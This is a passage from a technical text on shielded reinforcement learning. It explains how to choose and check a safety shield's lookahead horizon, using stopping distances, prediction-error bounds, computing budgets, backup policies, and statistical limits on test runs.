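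Suppose the buffer holds five packets and the agent proposes the slow setting for one step, after which the backup policy always chooses the fast one. If arrivals and departures are independent, the probability that the buffer runs empty is 0.0015% within 5 steps, 0.05% within 10 steps, and 0.3% within 40 steps. With an even division of the budget, the permitted risk is 0.1%. The shield in the experiments used a horizon of 5, so it would allow the action even though the risk over 40 steps is three times that limit. It would need a horizon of at least 14 to detect that the risk is too high.

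### Prediction errors set a ceiling

In a learned model, each extra step also adds error. Ambadkar and colleagues, whose shield plans with a learned linear model, have a formula for how much. Their model predicts the next state as Az + Bu + c, where z is the current state and u the action, and ε is the largest error in any variable after one step. If the safety rule limits the quantity pᵀz, the shield tightens the limit at step j of the plan by

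E_j = ε(‖pᵀ‖₁ + ‖pᵀA‖₁ + … + ‖pᵀA^(j−1)‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Each term is the most that the error of one earlier step can have grown to by step j.

In the balancing-stick example, the lean doubles at every step, so A = 2 and the margin at step j is (2ʲ − 1)ε. With ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.31 at step 5, 1.27 at step 7 and 2.55 at step 8. If the stick falls once it leans more than 2 in either direction, no plan of eight or more steps can pass the shield's check. In a system where errors halve at every step, the margin never exceeds 0.02 with the same ε, and only computing time limits the horizon.

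There can also be a minimum useful lookahead. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that one-step checks often fail when an action affects the safety limit only after a delay. For example, a motor command may change a robot's speed now and its position one step later. A check of the next position then gives the same result for every command.

Goodall and Belardinelli write that raising the horizon beyond H* takes more computing time but doesn't affect any guarantees. This holds if the shield uses exact probabilities. If it uses learned ones, the possible error in its risk estimate grows with the horizon. With an error of 0.1% per step, the possible error rises from 0.5 percentage points at H = 5 to 5 points at H = 50. By their theorem, keeping it at 0.5 points at H = 50 would take a hundred times as much data.

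### Estimating the detection horizon

A designer who can't compute H* can estimate it as follows:

1. Derive an upper limit from the physics, such as the longest time the system needs to stop.
2. Trace recorded failures back to the last state from which the agent could still have stayed safe.
3. Run the shield with increasing values of H until the violations stop.
4. Compare the result with the longest horizon that the shield can search in the time available for a decision.

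Physical limits give the strongest answer where they apply, as with the stopping time that Thomas and colleagues use for their car. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second stops in 6 seconds. At ten decisions per second, H* is at most 60, so a horizon of 61 is enough. The designer should use the weakest brakes the car may have and the most slippery road it may encounter. The calculation also relies on the obstacle staying still and a stopped car being safe.

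Some delays come from the safety rule itself. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest basing the horizon on the greatest distance from the initial state to a violation in the automaton that monitors the rule. This is sensible for a rule with a deadline. For the rule that gives a submarine 30 steps to bring a diver to the surface, they used a horizon of 50. But in Pac-Man, the automaton for "never meet the ghost" has only two states, one step apart, and they used a horizon of 20. The automaton doesn't represent how long a ghost takes to corner the player, so the designer has to add that time separately.

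Recorded failures are useful for choosing a horizon when the physics is too complicated to analyze. Giacobbe and colleagues' shallow properties rest on this idea, since they require that a safe strategy still exists at some point in the 10 frames before any violation. If this holds for every possible run, a horizon of 10 frames is enough.

Recordings contain only some of the possible runs, however, and the agent may have reached the violation faster than necessary. Suppose the car is at distance 14 with speed 4, accelerates to speed 5 and holds that speed, passing through distances 9 and 4 before crashing on the third step. Tracing the crash back finds a safe state three steps earlier, which suggests H = 3. But the shield needs H = 5 to block the acceleration. With H = 3 it would allow it, because the car can brake after accelerating and pass through distances 9, 5 and 2, staying unharmed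 for three steps.

The analysis therefore needs a second search, which looks for the actions that postpone the violation longest from each dead end in the recording. This search can take hours because no agent is waiting for the result. The longest delay it finds is only a lower bound on H*, because other dead ends may not appear in any recording.

### What a deadline allows

Suppose the shield has 0.1 seconds per decision, its simulator computes 100,000 steps per second, and the agent has 10 actions. The shield can then simulate 10,000 steps per decision.

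A full search to depth H simulates 10 + 10² + … + 10ᴴ steps. This comes to 1,110 steps for H = 3 and 11,110 for H = 4, so a budget of 10,000 steps limits the horizon to 3. At ten decisions per second, that covers 0.3 seconds. A single backup simulation can use the same budget to cover 10,000 steps, or almost 17 minutes. A simulator ten times as fast would add one step to the full search and multiply the backup horizon by ten.

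Much of this advantage disappears when outcomes are random. If the backup check needs 59 successful runs, as in the statistical test with a 5% error tolerance, each run can cover only 169 steps.

Actual planners may be far slower than this simulator. The planner of Banerjee and colleagues takes 0.4 seconds to examine 1,000 states. At that speed, a deadline of 0.1 seconds allows 250 states, enough for two full levels of a tree with ten actions per state but not for three. Their planner reaches a depth of 5 because it searches selectively, examining less than 1% of the 111,110 states in a full tree of that depth.

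### When the required horizon is unaffordable

The car needs a horizon of 61, but a full search can reach only 3. The designer can work around this limit in several ways, some of which preserve the proof of safety.

One option is to make H* smaller. If the car must be able to stop within two steps, a horizon of 3 is enough, but its top speed falls to 1 metre per second. The proof still holds as long as the shield also enforces this speed limit, which suits a warehouse robot better than a car on a motorway.

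The shield can also adapt its horizon to the current state. An action that leaves the toy car at speed 5 requires a horizon of 5, because a doomed car at that speed can postpone the crash for up to four more steps. If the action leaves the car at speed 1, a horizon of 1 is enough. The shield can therefore use a shorter search at low speed and still make the same decisions as the offline shield. To do this safely, the designer needs a proven upper limit on how long a doomed car can postpone the crash at each speed. The longest search must still meet the deadline.

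The agent can also make decisions less often. In the *Seaquest* experiments of Goodall and Belardinelli, each action lasts four frames, so horizons of 30 and 50 decisions cover 120 and 200 frames. In the budget above, a search three decisions deep would cover 12 simulator steps instead of 3 and simulate 4,440 steps in total, well within the limit. The proof still holds if the agent holds each action for four steps and the shield checks every step in between. The agent then reacts more slowly, which may shrink the winning region. If the number of repeats is random, the shield must allow for every possible number. Giacobbe and colleagues mention a common setup that picks 3, 4 or 5 repeats with equal probability, which leaves only three numbers to allow for.

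Another approach is to search one step ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. Repeating the shallow searches adds little work. With ten actions, searching to depths 1, 2 and 3 in turn takes 1,230 simulated steps, compared with 1,110 for depth 3 alone. Variable lookahead saves work by abandoning branches whose outcome is already settled. In an exact deterministic model, an action that fails at any depth is certain to lead to a violation, but one that passes is guaranteed safe only to the depth the shield has finished searching. The proof of permanent safety therefore holds only if the search reaches depth H* + 1 every time, including in the states where it is slowest.

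The shield can also search every action for the first few steps and then follow a single backup policy from each endpoint. If it searches two steps this way, the budget above leaves 98 backup steps for each of the 100 endpoints, for a total horizon of 100. Searching a third step raises the number of endpoints to 1,000 and leaves only 8 backup steps for each, so the total horizon drops to 11. The initial search lets the shield find manoeuvres that the backup policy lacks, such as swerving before braking. The backup method's proof still holds under the same assumptions if every accepted path ends in the terminal safe set. The shield should also store the last accepted plan, in case the next search finds none.

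If no backup policy can reach a terminal safe set within the horizon the shield has time to compute, a safety critic can estimate the danger beyond that horizon. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, a critic lets a robot with a two-step lookahead learn to avoid the conveyor belt that ends in acid. A critic adds little computing time, but its estimate is learned, so the safety proof no longer holds. A terminal safe set preserves the proof, but if the horizon is short, the agent has to stay close to the set.

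### Experiments that vary the horizon

In several experiments, looking further ahead helped a lot up to some horizon and little beyond it. The simulated car that brakes as late as possible crashed in some runs with 5 steps of lookahead, while 10 steps almost reproduced the winning region. On the cart-pole, most of the gain in reward came by N = 25. Giacobbe and colleagues report that 3 steps were enough to fix all the violated properties they considered simple. They used 5 steps in their main experiments, which can make the worst-case search 324 times as large as with 3 steps when there are 18 actions.

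Banerjee and colleagues' planner fits this pattern too. With the thick rotating walls, increasing planning from 1 to 5 steps improved the final results, but increasing it from 5 to 9 did not.

The learned value function probably explains why the longest plans stopped helping. Early in training, its estimates are poor, and a deeper plan relies on them less. Once the estimates are good, five steps of planning are enough. In this experiment, planning depth affected performance but not safety, because the separate recoverability check kept the robot safe at every depth.

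There is less evidence for learned models. Thomas and colleagues slightly preferred 10 steps to 5, but this doesn't show where compounding errors begin to outweigh the benefit of looking further ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli used horizons from 2 to 50 in RECREG, depending on the task. Their convergence proof relies on a long enough horizon in the model-based and model-free modes, but their ablations vary only the reward shaping and the reuse of experience, not the horizon.

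A lack of improvement as the horizon grows can also be misleading. In the experiment with two roads, the learned shield made no difference until its horizon reached 100, so a designer who tried only 10, 25, 50 and 75 might have concluded that lookahead was useless for this task.

### What it means when the violations stop

By raising the horizon H until violations stop, a designer can prove that a horizon is too short, but not that it is long enough. If the model is exact and deterministic and the run starts in the winning region, one violation proves that H is too short. If n independent runs produce no violations, they show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The final test should also use new runs, because if ten horizons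 each fail occasionally, the one that passed may have done so by chance.

Even this limit applies only to the agent and starting states in the test. With H = 3, the toy car never crashes from a standstill at distance 14, however many times it is run, but it can crash from distance 15. Further training can also change the result if it leads the agent into dead ends that the shield misses. In the media-streaming task, both learned versions of RECREG met the required 96% safety level with a horizon of 5, even though that horizon can hide most of an action's risk. Their success is evidence about those agents' behaviour but doesn't establish that the horizon was adequate.

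A designer can learn more by repeating the shield's check offline with a much longer horizon, in each state the agent visits, than by counting violations. In an exact deterministic model, any action that passes the short check but fails the long one shows that H is too short, even if the agent never took that action. A program can also simulate a backup policy after each action the shield allows. If the policy reaches a terminal safe set without a violation, that action is safe, whatever the horizon. Showing this for every allowed action in every state the agent can reach proves that H is long enough, but checking only the visited states leaves the others untested.
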